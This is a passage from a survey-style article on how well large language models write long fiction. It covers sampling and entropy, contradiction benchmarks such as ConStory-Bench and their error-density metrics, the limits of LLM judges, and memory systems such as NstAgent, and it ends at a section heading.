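# Limits of long-form coherence, emotional portrayal and literary devices in text written by large language models

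## What long-form writing asks of a language model and how it is tested

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People increasingly use these models to write fiction. Until recently, a model could write a few thousand words per request. By 2025 it could write tens of thousands (Wan and Chen, 2026, *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*), and researchers began to ask whether texts of that length keep their facts the same from chapter to chapter, whether their plots lead anywhere, and whether anyone would want to read them. The answers depend a good deal on the method of measurement and the age of the model.

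### How a model writes

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "She put the key in the", it might give "lock" 90 percent and "drawer" 10 percent. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop and its simplest form, greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The usual method for stories is sampling, which picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would choose "drawer" about one time in ten.

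Two settings change how the model picks each token. Temperature controls how strongly it favors the likelier tokens. At 1.0 the probabilities stay as they are, at 0.5 a 90/10 choice between two tokens becomes roughly 99/1, and at 2.0 it becomes 75/25. Nucleus sampling keeps only the likeliest tokens whose probabilities together reach a set total, such as 95 percent. Users cannot always change these settings. According to the documentation page *Claude Fable 5* from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, that Anthropic model from June 2026 accepts only a temperature of 1.0.

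Entropy measures how undecided a model is about its next token:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th candidate, and entropy is measured in bits. An even choice between "lock" and "drawer" has an entropy of 1 bit, while the 90/10 choice has about 0.47 bits. Entropy is zero when the next token is certain and about 4.3 bits when twenty tokens are equally likely. Researchers average it over a sentence or a whole story to see where a model had many plausible options and where it had almost none. Entropy is calculated from the options before one is drawn, so a high value can precede either a good surprise or a mistake.

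The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, including both the request and what the model has written so far. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, for a model released in September 2026, lists a window of one million tokens, or about 555,000 words, which is enough for several novels. The same page lists a limit of 128,000 tokens for a single output, or about 71,000 words at the same ratio. A million tokens held about 750,000 words on Anthropic's older models, which split text into tokens differently.

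In one-pass generation, the model writes a whole text in a single call, token by token, without revising anything. If a locked room becomes important in chapter nine, the model can't return to chapter one to plant the key, as a novelist could. The alternative is to call the model many times. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind writing tool that can plan a story scene by scene, draft several candidates for each part, have a model list their strengths and faults, and keep the best. The team's own evaluations favoured this over a first draft, though it made users wait much longer.

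Training also shapes the prose. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it extends the opening of a story but may respond to a request for a story with more requests. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and produces answers its raters like. Some post-trained models also write out reasoning before they answer. Tests of long fiction mostly use post-trained models because the tests begin with an instruction.

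### Length, consistency, coherence and literary quality

Discussions of long-form writing often treat four different achievements as one. The simplest is reaching the requested length, which models still don't do reliably. Wan and Chen asked for 10,000-word stories in one pass and accepted anything within 20 percent of the target. DeepSeek-V4-Flash met that standard on 21 percent of first attempts, and GPT-5.6 Luna on 74 percent. Older models fell much further short. In *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o averaged 1,241 words when asked for 8,000 to 10,000.

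A text is consistent if none of its statements contradict each other. Coherence is broader and also requires the parts to connect and build towards something. Literary quality is broader still and much harder to define, since it includes the prose, the characters, the originality of the idea and anything else that makes a story worth reading.

A story can reach the requested length and keep its facts consistent without developing its plot. Suppose someone asks for a 10,000-word story in five chapters. In the first, Ines, a 41-year-old piano tuner, inherits a house in a river town from an uncle she never met and finds one room locked. In the second, she tunes the school's piano. In the third, she quarrels with a neighbour over a fence, and they make up. In the fourth, the river floods the lower road and goes down again. In the fifth, she sells the house, drives home and reflects that home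 is where the heart is. The story is exactly 10,000 words long, and Ines's age, the colour of her car and the location of the locked room stay the same throughout. But nobody ever opens the room, and with the dates changed, the middle three chapters could be reordered without readers noticing.

The story is long and consistent but has very little else. A few changes would make it coherent. The flood could drive the neighbour into Ines's house, where the two of them force the door to get above the water and find the deed that settles the dispute over the fence. The story might still be dull and its ending sentimental.

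The same plot illustrates the basic terms for discussing fiction. The plot is what happens and how one event causes another. A narrator can tell the events in a different order, for example by opening with the sale of the house and working backwards. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, use the scholarly terms *fabula* for the events in time order and *discourse* for their presentation. The fence quarrel is a subplot, a smaller line of action beside the main one. Foreshadowing is an early hint of a later event, and the locked room looks like foreshadowing until the book ends without using it. A theme is the general subject of a story, which here might be what people owe to relatives they never knew.

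Researchers define coherence in different ways. *OpeNLGauge* (2025) notes that some papers define it as logical consistency plus narrative flow, while others consider only whether a story "makes sense". On the five-point scale in *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026), a story gets full marks for coherence if it makes sense from beginning to end, as the piano tuner's story arguably does. The four-level scale in *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) reserves its top level for stories in which every event and character follows from what came before, so the same story would drop at least a level for its loose ends. Coherence scores from two papers can therefore measure different things.

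A method can improve one quality of a text and damage another, so Wan and Chen score consistency and writing quality separately. Using GPT-5.6 Luna, they tested StoryWriter, an existing system that works from an event plan and a compressed record of earlier chapters. It produced slightly fewer contradictions than one-pass generation, but its writing-quality score was clearly lower, 8.4 against 9.2.

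### Four kinds of test

*NarraBench* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) sorts fifty aspects of narrative understanding by how much the answer depends on the reader. A character's name has one right answer. Most readers, though perhaps not all, will agree on what the subplots are. Suspense, the moral of the story and the meaning of a metaphor vary from reader to reader. The four common kinds of test suit different parts of this range.

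Counting contradictions is the most factual of these tests because anyone can check the findings against the text. Li and colleagues have a language model scan a story for one category of error at a time, pull out suspicious passages, compare them in pairs, and record each contradiction with exact quotations. One example is a lady in Victorian London who takes out an iPhone. Their list of errors also includes abandoned plot elements, so the locked room in the piano tuner's story could count as one. The list doesn't cover that story's interchangeable chapters or greeting-card ending, so those would pass. Raw counts also mislead when stories differ in length. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both averaged 0.09 errors per story in the test by Li and colleagues, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. Researchers therefore usually divide the count by length to get the consistency error density. Even then,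 *ConWriter* (2026) warns that a story much shorter than requested can look more consistent than it is. Very long texts are also hard to check, and Wan and Chen found that a model reading 50,000 or 100,000 words at once misses many of the contradictions.

Narrative-feature analysis describes how a story is built, apart from its wording. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 304 fixed questions about each of 61,608 stories, such as how often the narrative jumps in time, or whether the protagonist's choices or outside events bring about the ending. These answers let researchers compare thousands of stories and find patterns that no single story would reveal. They don't measure quality, since a straight timeline suits some stories perfectly well, and their accuracy depends on how well the model reads each story. Russell and colleagues compared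 240 answers with human ones and found close agreement (0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). In *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, Sedaghat Payam (2026) reviewed 14 of the features in 200 stories and found that agreement varied widely. The reviewed answers matched the model's in 85.5 percent of stories on whether the narration is in the first or third person, in 34.5 percent on how fully the ending closes the story, and in 2.5 percent on which types of relationship appear, where the whole list had to be identical. The features closest to plain fact are therefore the safest to use. Sedaghat Payam's check covers far more answers than the *StoryScope* one, but it relies on a single reviewer who started from machine-made labels.

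An LLM judge is a language model that scores a text or picks the better of two. The researcher supplies the story, a list of criteria and often a description of what each score means. This is cheap enough to run on thousands of stories and, unlike counting contradictions, can assess any quality, including style and emotional force. *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024), a survey of evaluation methods, cites earlier work in which comparing two texts proved easier and more robust than scoring each alone. But a single score rarely shows which qualities of the story earned it, and a high score is no evidence that a person would finish the story. Contradiction counting and feature analysis also rely on language models, but they address narrower questions, and a reader can check their results against the text.

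Human readers remain the standard for everything else. *Towards a Linguistic Evaluation of Narratives* (2026) calls human evaluation the "gold standard" but acknowledges that it is slow and expensive. Only a reader can report having been bored, moved or fooled. But an editor and a casual reader may want opposite things from the same page. Few readers will keep track of eye colours and dates over 100,000 words, so a reader's enjoyment is weak evidence that a text is consistent. *Text-to-Text Automatic Story Generation* (Ma, Susilo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 papers from 2021 to early 2025 and found human evaluation in 32 of them and LLM judges in 12. It found no standard procedure for either, which makes it hard to compare results between papers.

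### The view in 2023 and 2024, and why results age

Around 2023 and 2024, the common opinion of model fiction was that it was fluent but clichéd and weak over length. The studies behind this opinion are now dated, but later work still examines the same questions. Ma and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment with epic-style stories in which human authors did better than the models on originality and humour, while the strongest models did better on readability and keeping to the genre. In 2024 another team compared GPT-4 with a professional novelist, and literary experts rated the model lower on every dimension. Mirowski and colleagues report that writers who worked with models complained of repetition, stock phrases, missing subtext and predictable, moralising endings. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) collects similar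 findings and adds weak suspense and trouble keeping a long narrative coherent.

Much of that research did not test long fiction. ROCStories, the dataset Ma and colleagues encountered most often, consists of five-sentence stories. Stories in WritingPrompts, the second most common, average about 59 sentences. Findings from such short texts, favorable or not, are weak evidence of how well a model can write a novel.

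Models also change faster than studies of them can be published, so any judgment of "AI writing" needs to name the model and the date. Mirowski and colleagues ran their study on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by February 2026 their tool used Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers can remove a habit once people start to mock it. Russell and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer em dashes than its predecessors. Further training on specific writers' works can also change the results. In a 2025 experiment that Mirowski and colleagues cite, models trained this way produced short passages in those writers' styles that succeeded with expert judges who did not know the source.

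Russell and colleagues expect models' habits of construction to last longer than their habits of wording, because changing how a story is built takes a rewrite, while deleting a dash is easy. Their corpus includes only one version of each model, so it cannot yet be used to test that prediction.

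## Contradictions of fact, time and place

ConStory-Bench, published by Li and colleagues in 2026, is the best-known test for contradictions in long stories, and several other teams have reused it. The broad patterns in its results have held up with newer models, but the main figures are less reliable because they depend on how long the stories are, which language model checks them, and how that model's instructions are worded.

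### How ConStory-Bench works

Li and colleagues started from stories and writing requests in seven public collections. They had OpenAI's o4-mini model turn each one into a prompt asking for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words, then removed near-duplicates and trivial cases. That left 2,000 prompts of four types:

- Generation (751 prompts) gives the model only a minimal premise.
- Continuation (432) asks it to extend an opening.
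- Expansion (422) asks it to flesh out a fairly complete plot. In one example, a pizza-shop manager in rural Alaska makes a late delivery himself and runs into a bull moose.
- Completion (395) fixes the beginning and the end and leaves the middle open.

The types are more alike than their names suggest. Li and colleagues' example of a continuation prompt describes an opening scene but includes no text to continue.

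They sort errors into five categories with 19 subtypes:

| Category | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | dates and seasons; durations; one character in two places at once; effects without causes; faulty causal logic; abandoned plot elements |
| Characterization | memory; knowledge; fluctuating skills; forgotten abilities |
| World-building | broken world rules; broken social norms; geography |
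| Factual detail | appearance; names; quantities |
| Narrative style | perspective; tone; style shifts |

Some of these are not strictly contradictions. In one example from the checker's instructions, a man slips on a banana peel at a solemn funeral. This counts as a tone error, although no two statements in the story conflict.

The checker, also o4-mini, does the scanning, pairing and recording described earlier. The pairing stage removes some false alarms, and a fourth stage puts everything in a standard report that gives the exact position of each quotation. In one story, the checker found a twin whose eyes were blue in paragraph 6 and emerald in paragraph 17.

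Li and colleagues then calculate the consistency error density (CED) of each story from its error count $e$ and its word count $w$:

$$\mathrm{CED} = \frac{e}{w/10{,}000}$$

A model's score is the average over its stories, and lower is better. A story with 2 errors in 8,000 words has a CED of 2.5. An error-free story scores zero at any length, however, so Li and colleagues also give each story a score that rewards length:

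$$Q = \frac{w}{1+e}$$

The 8,000-word story with 2 errors has a $Q$ of about 2,667, lower than that of an error-free 3,000-word story. For each prompt, Li and colleagues rank all the models' stories by $Q$, then average each model's ranks.

According to Wan and Chen, the released code calculates $e$ by counting how many of the 19 subtypes occur at least once, not the total number of errors. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) describes the official checker in the same way. A heroine whose eyes change colour six times therefore raises $e$ no more than one whose eyes change once. Averaging story by story also gives short stories a lot of weight, since one error in a 500-word story produces a CED of 20.

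### Results for the models of 2025

The table gives the main results for seven of the systems. LongWriter-Zero and LongAlign-13B are models with extra training for long texts.

| Model | CED | Average rank | Average words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.113 | 3.05 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 7.79 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 4.90 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
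| LongWriter-Zero | 0.669 | 5.45 | 13,393 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 17.59 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 18.07 | 1,442 | 0.38 |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.664 | 18.88 | 1,624 | 0.20 |

GPT-5 made about one error in every eleven stories by this count. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower error density than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but ranked worse because its stories were much shorter.

The scores above 3 look worse than they are. LongAlign-13B averaged fewer errors per story than Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet its CED is seven times as high. It was asked for 8,000 words, but nine in ten of its stories had under 1,000, so a single error in one of them counts heavily. Dividing its total errors by its total words gives a density of about 1.2, a third of the published figure. That is still a weak result, but the shortness of the stories is the bigger failure.

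Most contradictions involve factual details or timelines. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the error density was 0.224 for factual detail and 0.128 for timeline and plot, against 0.017 for characterization. The same two categories still made up 65 and 71 percent of the contradictions when Wan and Chen tested one-pass stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna with a different judge. The most common subtype for both models was mismatched quantities, such as ages that don't fit the dates. Factual errors also tend to appear in the same stories as errors of character and world-building, though the correlations are modest (0.30 and 0.26). Style errors occur more or less independently of the rest.

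Most models made more errors when the prompt contained less material. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an error density of 0.67 on generation prompts and 0.39 on continuation prompts. GPT-5 was an exception, with its highest error density, 0.19, on completion prompts.

Errors grew roughly in line with text length, which justifies dividing by length. The correlation was much stronger for some models than for others, at 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

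### Where errors fall, and how sure the model was

Li and colleagues recorded where each story first establishes a fact and where it contradicts that fact. For most types of error, the fact appears on average 20 to 24 percent of the way through the story and the contradiction at 34 to 49 percent. The average gap was 31 percent of the story for geographical contradictions and 30 percent for contradictions of date or season. In a 9,000-word story, that is nearly 3,000 words, or several scenes. The gap was under 5 percent for confusions of perspective, such as a slip from "she" to "I", which usually happen within a scene.

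Li and colleagues conclude that errors cluster around the middle of a story. If the two contradictory passages fell at random, the later one would come two thirds of the way through on average, so these contradictions come earlier than expected by chance. Contradictions may really tend to occur early, perhaps because stories restate most facts soon after introducing them. But a checker that catches more errors in the first half would produce the same pattern. The figures for single models are also unreliable. GPT-5's contradictions of date came 91 percent of the way through on average, but the checker found only about 180 errors of all kinds in its 1,990 stories.

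Li and colleagues also measured entropy in stories by two small open models. In passages with errors, entropy was 12 percent higher than in the whole text for Qwen3-30B (1.28 bits against 1.14) and 19 percent higher for Qwen3-4B (1.28 against 1.07). They suggest using rises in entropy as an early warning that prompts a writing system to stop and check its work. *ConWriter* describes a similar system that uses uncertainty to decide which sentences need closer checking.

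A weakness of this comparison is that it sets erroneous passages against whole stories rather than against correct passages of the same kind. A model has more options when it gives someone's age or eye colour than when it finishes a stock phrase, whether or not it gets the fact right. This may account for some of the 12 and 19 percent.

### What the checker and human readers miss

To test the checker, Li and colleagues generated 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, 200 in each category. The checker found 55 percent of the planted errors, and 88 percent of everything it flagged matched one. Two professional web novelists who looked for the same errors found far fewer, 17 percent according to the paper's text and an average of 14 percent according to its table.

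The novelists who caught 17 percent of the contradictions were skimming, and a careful reader such as a copy editor would surely catch more. The novelists earned one dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days. If these stories were as long as the ones the same model wrote for the benchmark, about 5,400 words, each novelist had to check more than half a million words per day, which would take about 36 hours at an ordinary reading pace.

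The novelists' detection rates may still be a fair guide to what a casual reader notices. They caught 24 percent of the character errors but only 7 percent of the factual ones, and factual errors are among the most common in model fiction. Casual readers would probably miss many of the contradictions that count toward a CED score. Whether a contradiction matters also depends on the story, but CED gives the same weight to a wrong date that ruins a detective novel as to a bakery on the wrong side of the street, which few readers care about.

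The published error densities are also too low, because the checker misses some errors. If it misses natural errors as often as planted ones, GPT-5's real density is nearer 0.2 than 0.1, which is still very good.

False alarms are harder to judge. Li and colleagues print five detections as representative examples, and on the quoted lines alone, three of them look like misreadings:

- A narrator has been hitchhiking since "a full decade before the millennium turned" and later says he has done it for about six years. The checker took the first statement to mean ten years on the road. If the story is set in 1996, both are true.
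- Another narrator lives beneath the ruins of a forgotten opera house and later describes a night when it was full of life. That could easily be a memory.
- A first-person narrator describes the cabin he is standing in, and the checker reports a shift from third person to first.

The surrounding text might show that the checker was right in these cases. Still, a test with obvious planted errors may not show how often the checker misreads ordinary prose.

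Li and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate contradictions are a separate problem. Their method treats every contradiction as an error, including those that set up a twist. Suppose a narrator tells a detective in chapter two that she never met the dead man, then admits in chapter nine that she was married to him. A reader would enjoy the reversal, but the checker may well record it as a memory error. Unreliable narration depends on statements that turn out to be false, so a model that never attempts it has an advantage on this test.

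Better instructions could help with the simpler cases. For a judge they used to train a model, Wan and Chen listed things that are not contradictions, including quoted lies, disputed testimony and dreams. That works when the text makes clear that someone is lying. It's less likely to work when the reader has to figure out the lie, which is often the point of such a story.

### Stories longer than 10,000 words

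CED becomes unreliable on much longer texts because the judge doesn't list every contradiction. Wan and Chen first noticed this with whole stories by an early version of NstAgent, their system for writing novels. CED fell from 1.47 at 20,000 words to 0.87 at 50,000 and 0.50 at 100,000, which made the longer stories look more consistent than they were. The judge reported 3.7 contradictions per story at 20,000 words and only 9.3 at 100,000, though the text was five times as long.

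Counting subtypes makes this worse because there are only 19 of them. A 100,000-word story can therefore never score above 1.9, however many contradictions it contains, while a 10,000-word story can score as high as 19.

Wan and Chen's solution is to keep the amount of text under examination roughly constant by inserting a marker about 10,000 words before the end of the story. In a 100,000-word story with 40 chapters, the last four chapters follow the marker. The judge still reads the whole story but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. Wan and Chen then divide the number of contradictions by the number of words after the marker. For example, if a scar is on the left cheek in chapter 3, the judge would report it being on the right cheek in chapter 38 but not in chapter 20. With this method and a stronger judge, a later version of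 NstAgent no longer seemed to improve with length.

The method only works if the judge can use a fact from 90,000 words earlier. Wan and Chen tested this by planting 120 pairs of contradictory statements in stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words, with up to about 101,000 words between the two statements. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, identified and correctly categorized 119 of the 120 contradictions, and distance made no difference. A weaker judge's success rate had fallen from 93 percent in the shorter stories to 53 percent in the longer ones.

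These planted statements were explicit and conspicuous, so the result is weak evidence about subtle errors. The judge also raised many false alarms. When Wan and Chen planted 24 pairs of statements that agreed with each other, the judge reported 6 of the pairs as the type of contradiction being tested. It also tended to classify one planted error under about four subtypes.

The window covers only the end of a novel, so the count omits contradictions in the middle that the last chapters never touch. Abandoned plot elements are an exception, because the judge looks for them across the whole book. Wan and Chen still divide by the words in the window, however, so this subtype makes up a growing share of the total as stories get longer. For NstAgent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, it rose from 15 percent of contradictions at 10,000 words to 26 percent at 100,000.

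### Why scores from different judges cannot be compared

Wan and Chen's figures for one-pass stories of 10,000 words are 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, or 8.0 and 9.3 when they count every contradiction instead of every subtype. Next to GPT-5's 0.113, these look like a collapse. But the numbers come from different judges, and the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash show how much that can matter:

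| Source | Model | Judge | Target length | CED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5 | o4-mini | 8,000–10,000 words | 0.11 |
| *ConWriter* | GPT-5 | o4-mini | 3,000 words | 0.31 |
| *ConWriter* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | o4-mini | 3,000 words | 1.07 |
| Wan and Chen | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10,000 words | 6.2 |
| Wan and Chen | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10,000 words | 5.4 |

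The same model scores about 1 with one judge and about 6 with another. Differences between the judges could easily produce a gap this large, since o4-mini missed 45 percent of the planted errors in its own validation and DeepSeek-V4-Pro flags a quarter of harmless pairs. The prompts and lengths also differ, so the judge may not explain the whole gap.

Even the wording of the instructions can change the result. Wan and Chen's judge is instructed to report only errors that come after the marker. In a test on 20 stories of 10,000 words, it raised little more than a third as many alerts without the marker as it did with every chapter marked. About the same proportion of alerts were correct in both runs. With the marker, the judge found about 91 percent of the real errors that either run turned up, compared with 38 percent without it.

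The same caution applies to *MUSE* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested a system that plans, drafts and revises a story in stages. The system ran on two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Its error densities on ConStory-Bench were in the low single digits. If those figures were comparable with GPT-5's from 2025, all four newer models would be many times worse than GPT-5 was on its own, even with the help of planning and revision. It is far more likely that the two teams applied the test differently.

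Small samples also make models hard to compare. The *ConWriter* tests used 20 stories per setting. GPT-5's score of 0.31 corresponds to two flagged errors in 20 stories, while GPT-5.4-nano, a much smaller model, scored a perfect zero. Two flagged errors are too few to show that the smaller model writes more consistently. Comparisons are reliable only within a single study that uses the same judge, prompts and lengths for every model, and preferably many stories.

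### Consistency and richness

A story in which little happens has few facts to contradict, so *When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures both consistency and how much happens. Its test, WSE-bench, works like a text adventure. The model continues a story and offers the player options, the test picks one according to a fixed sequence, and the model carries on for up to 20 steps. The stories begin in settings such as a Chinese city in 1100 or the first act of *Hamlet*. The team ran 12 models, including GPT-5.6-sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, through 6,048 of these stories.

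Their definition of a contradiction is stricter than that of Li and colleagues. The earlier text must establish a fact, the new text must establish an incompatible fact about the same thing at the same time, and nothing in the new text may explain the change. A wound that vanishes is a contradiction unless the story mentions a healer. Changes in style and tone don't count. Three language models vote on each step, and the majority agreed with human readers about 86 percent of the time in a check on 120 stories.

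The consistency score is the percentage of stories still free of contradictions, averaged over the 20 steps. If the first contradiction in every story came at step 11, the score would be 50. The richness score combines how often significant developments occur with how varied they are, and repetition and padding add nothing to it.

No model led on both consistency and richness. GPT-5.6-sol had the highest consistency, at 99.0 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the richest stories, at 68.0, but they contradicted themselves more. Lower richness did not always bring higher consistency, however. Grok-4.3 scored only 40.8 for richness, and in every set-up that Chen and colleagues tried, some other model did at least as well on both measures.

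The trade-off is clearer when the same model is tested in different set-ups. In the basic version, one narrator decides what everyone does. Chen and colleagues also tried using a separate model call for each character other than the player's, to propose that character's next action. For the six strongest models, this raised richness by 14.6 points and lowered consistency by 2.7. That seems worthwhile for most kinds of fiction, though perhaps not for a murder mystery.

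Chen and colleagues also found that stories that began from famous plays, such as *Hamlet* or *The Cherry Orchard*, were about as consistent as the others. They had suspected that these stories would be less consistent, because a model might drift back towards the plot it learned in training.

Models again had the most trouble with time, which was the most common subject of their first contradictions. In the strongest models, conflicts about time typically appeared around step 11. Across all types, 56 percent of these models' first contradictions came after step 10, so a test half as long would have missed most of them.

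Chen and colleagues tested whether a model stays more consistent when it keeps a structured record of the characters, relationships and facts and updates it after every step. For the strongest models, consistency changed by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. But these models already had the full text of the story at every step, so the record gave them no new information.

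## Keeping track of a story at novel length

To write a novel, a model must be able to produce enough text. When Wan and Chen asked for 10,000 words in one pass, DeepSeek-V4-Flash met the target in only 21 percent of attempts and GPT-5.6 Luna in 74 percent, so each accepted story took an average of 1.9 and 1.3 calls, respectively. They didn't try 20,000 words in one pass because their limit of 32,768 tokens per call also had to cover the model's reasoning, which left little or no room for a story of that length.

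### Length in a single call

A model can also miss the target by a different amount each time. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, built a benchmark, VOLTBench, that sends each request five times. The requests ask for 5 to 500 sections, for example a novel about a man called Jeff with a minimum number of words per chapter. The benchmark expresses the spread of lengths as a share of the average:

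$$\mathrm{LVC} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average length over the five runs and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If a model's stories average 1,000 words with a standard deviation of 300, its LVC is 30 percent. The table gives results when models were asked for 100 sections and 20,000 words in total.

| Model | Average words | LVC | Average sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 1.9% | 2 |
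| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 33.9% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 8.6% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 2.2% | 21 |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45.4% | 45 |

A low LVC does not by itself mean that a model did well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest LVC in the table because it stopped after two sections every time. LongWriter-8B, which has extra training for long texts, wrote the most but was the least predictable.

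Some models stopped early, often with a sign-off such as "I hope these sections are helpful." Others wrote the first few sections and then jumped to the last. They failed about half the time on requests for up to 50 sections, and every model failed beyond 50. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-5.6 Luna's 74 percent suggests that newer ones do better, at least at 10,000 words.

He et al. looked for warning signs in the models' attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it chooses the next one. In two small Qwen2.5 models writing a 40-section diary, attention to the instructions rose briefly at the start of each new section. In one model, it fell almost to zero after about 1,500 tokens, and the model began to repeat itself. In the other, it spiked unusually high just before the model skipped to the final section. They treat the link as a correlation because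 the training data or the handling of long texts could also explain the failures.

Their remedy, GLoBo, adjusts token probabilities as the model writes. It blocks the token that ends a text, along with stock sign-offs, until the last section. Once a section is long enough, GLoBo makes the next heading much more likely at the end of a sentence. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 15,651 words with GLoBo and 445 without it, and an LLM judge gave its stories the same quality score, 86.7 percent, either way. GLoBo needs direct control over token probabilities, which most commercial models don't offer. It also doesn't keep facts from early chapters available in later ones.

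### Outlines, summaries and knowledge graphs

Most systems for longer fiction call the model at least once per chapter. A program can then count the words in a chapter and ask for a rewrite if there are too few. But in each new call, the model has access only to the parts of earlier chapters that the program includes in the prompt, so the system needs some form of memory.

An outline keeps the main events in order, but it can't include details that the model adds later. Suppose the outline of the piano tuner's story has Ines find a locked room but doesn't mention the key. If the model writes in chapter one that the key is inside the piano, the outline won't include that detail when the model writes chapter four.

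A rolling summary can hold such details. After each chapter, the model rewrites its summary of the story so far, which goes into the next prompt. But each version paraphrases the one before, which can change details. Wan and Chen give an example from a 100,000-word horror story by GPT-5.6 Luna about a videotape that implants false childhood memories in anyone born after 1990. The characters keep repeating birth dates because these determine who can safely go near the tape. A Dr. Vale gives her birth year as 1961, but the summary later says "approximately 1963", and near the end of the story her birth date is 6 February 1963. By then the summary was over 4,000 words long, so it had ample room for a date.

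A knowledge graph stores facts as separate links, such as "Ines owns the house", and retrieves the ones that seem relevant to the next chapter. This avoids the paraphrasing but takes many model calls. DOME, a 2025 system of this kind, made about 3,500 calls to write one 10,000-word story with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This cost 76 cents, compared with 2 cents for a story written in one pass.

DOME's stories were also the least consistent in the comparison. The judge found 16.8 contradictions per 10,000 words with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 11.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 9.3 and 8.0 for one-pass stories. StoryWriter did slightly better than one-pass generation on Luna but worse on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at 11.8. Wan and Chen had to adapt both systems and ran DOME on only 20 prompts, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Still, adding a memory doesn't guarantee a more consistent story.

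### How NstAgent keeps a narrative state

NstAgent, Wan and Chen's own system, replaces the summary with a structured record called the narrative state. It has three parts:

- Character states: each character's current location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition.
- Past events: things that have happened, may matter later and are not already in the outline.
- Future requirements: what the story still owes the reader, such as the answer to a question or the use of a planted clue.

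The system works as follows:

1. The model writes a premise and a chapter outline with a title, a description and a target length for each chapter. For longer books it first writes a synopsis and divides the story into acts. The outline then stays fixed.
2. For each chapter, the program gives the model the original request, the whole outline and the current state, but no text from earlier chapters.
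3. The model can look back if it chooses to. It may read up to three earlier chapters in full and run up to five searches, each of which returns at most eight short passages.
4. It writes the chapter. If the length is more than 20 percent off target, the program reports the word count and asks for another draft.
5. It may correct up to three factual errors in the new chapter or an earlier one, but it may not polish the style.
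6. It updates the state once, and the program moves on to the next chapter.

If $C$, $P$ and $F$ are the character states, past events and future requirements after chapter $t$, the update is:

$$C_t = C_{t-1} \triangleleft \Delta C_t, \qquad P_t = P_{t-1} \cup \Delta P_t, \qquad F_t = (F_{t-1} \cup F_t^{+}) \setminus F_t^{-}$$

The symbol $\triangleleft$ means that a new description of a character replaces the old one. New events $\Delta P_t$ are added to a list and stay there. New promises $F_t^{+}$ are added to a separate list, and those fulfilled in the chapter, $F_t^{-}$, are removed. Each event and promise has a fixed label, so the model can change one entry without rewriting the rest.

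One example is a 20,000-word fantasy by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose hero, Kaelen, carries a prophecy-stone that sings when he meets another of the chosen heroes. After the second chapter, the model added a future requirement that the stone "must be shown to respond to the presence of other unbounded souls". This requirement was therefore in the prompt for the third chapter, where the model fulfilled it and took it off the list. The state also recorded the stone's singing for Nerys and for Cyra as separate past events, which stayed in the prompt for the rest of the book.

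Wan and Chen had the same model write from the same outline with a rolling summary. The stone again sang for Nerys and Cyra, but by the ninth chapter the summary had changed the singing to humming and pulsing and added that the stone had never sung for Kaelen. The model then wrote that the stone was singing for the first time since an event called the Ember-Scar, which contradicted both earlier scenes.

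The model had to remember Kaelen's promise for only one chapter, so it is weak evidence about clues that it must remember for thirty. The 20,000-word fantasy kept all sixteen of its promises, but the average 100,000-word story ended with about nine still listed as open. In one of these longer stories, a villain drains a widow's grief by ringing a bell, and the state includes an entry that he will want more victims, which was still open when the book ended. Some open entries may be deliberate loose ends or promises that the model kept but failed to remove from the list. The fixed outline probably contributes too, because it has no chapter set aside for promises that the model adds while writing.

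### NstAgent from 10,000 to 100,000 words

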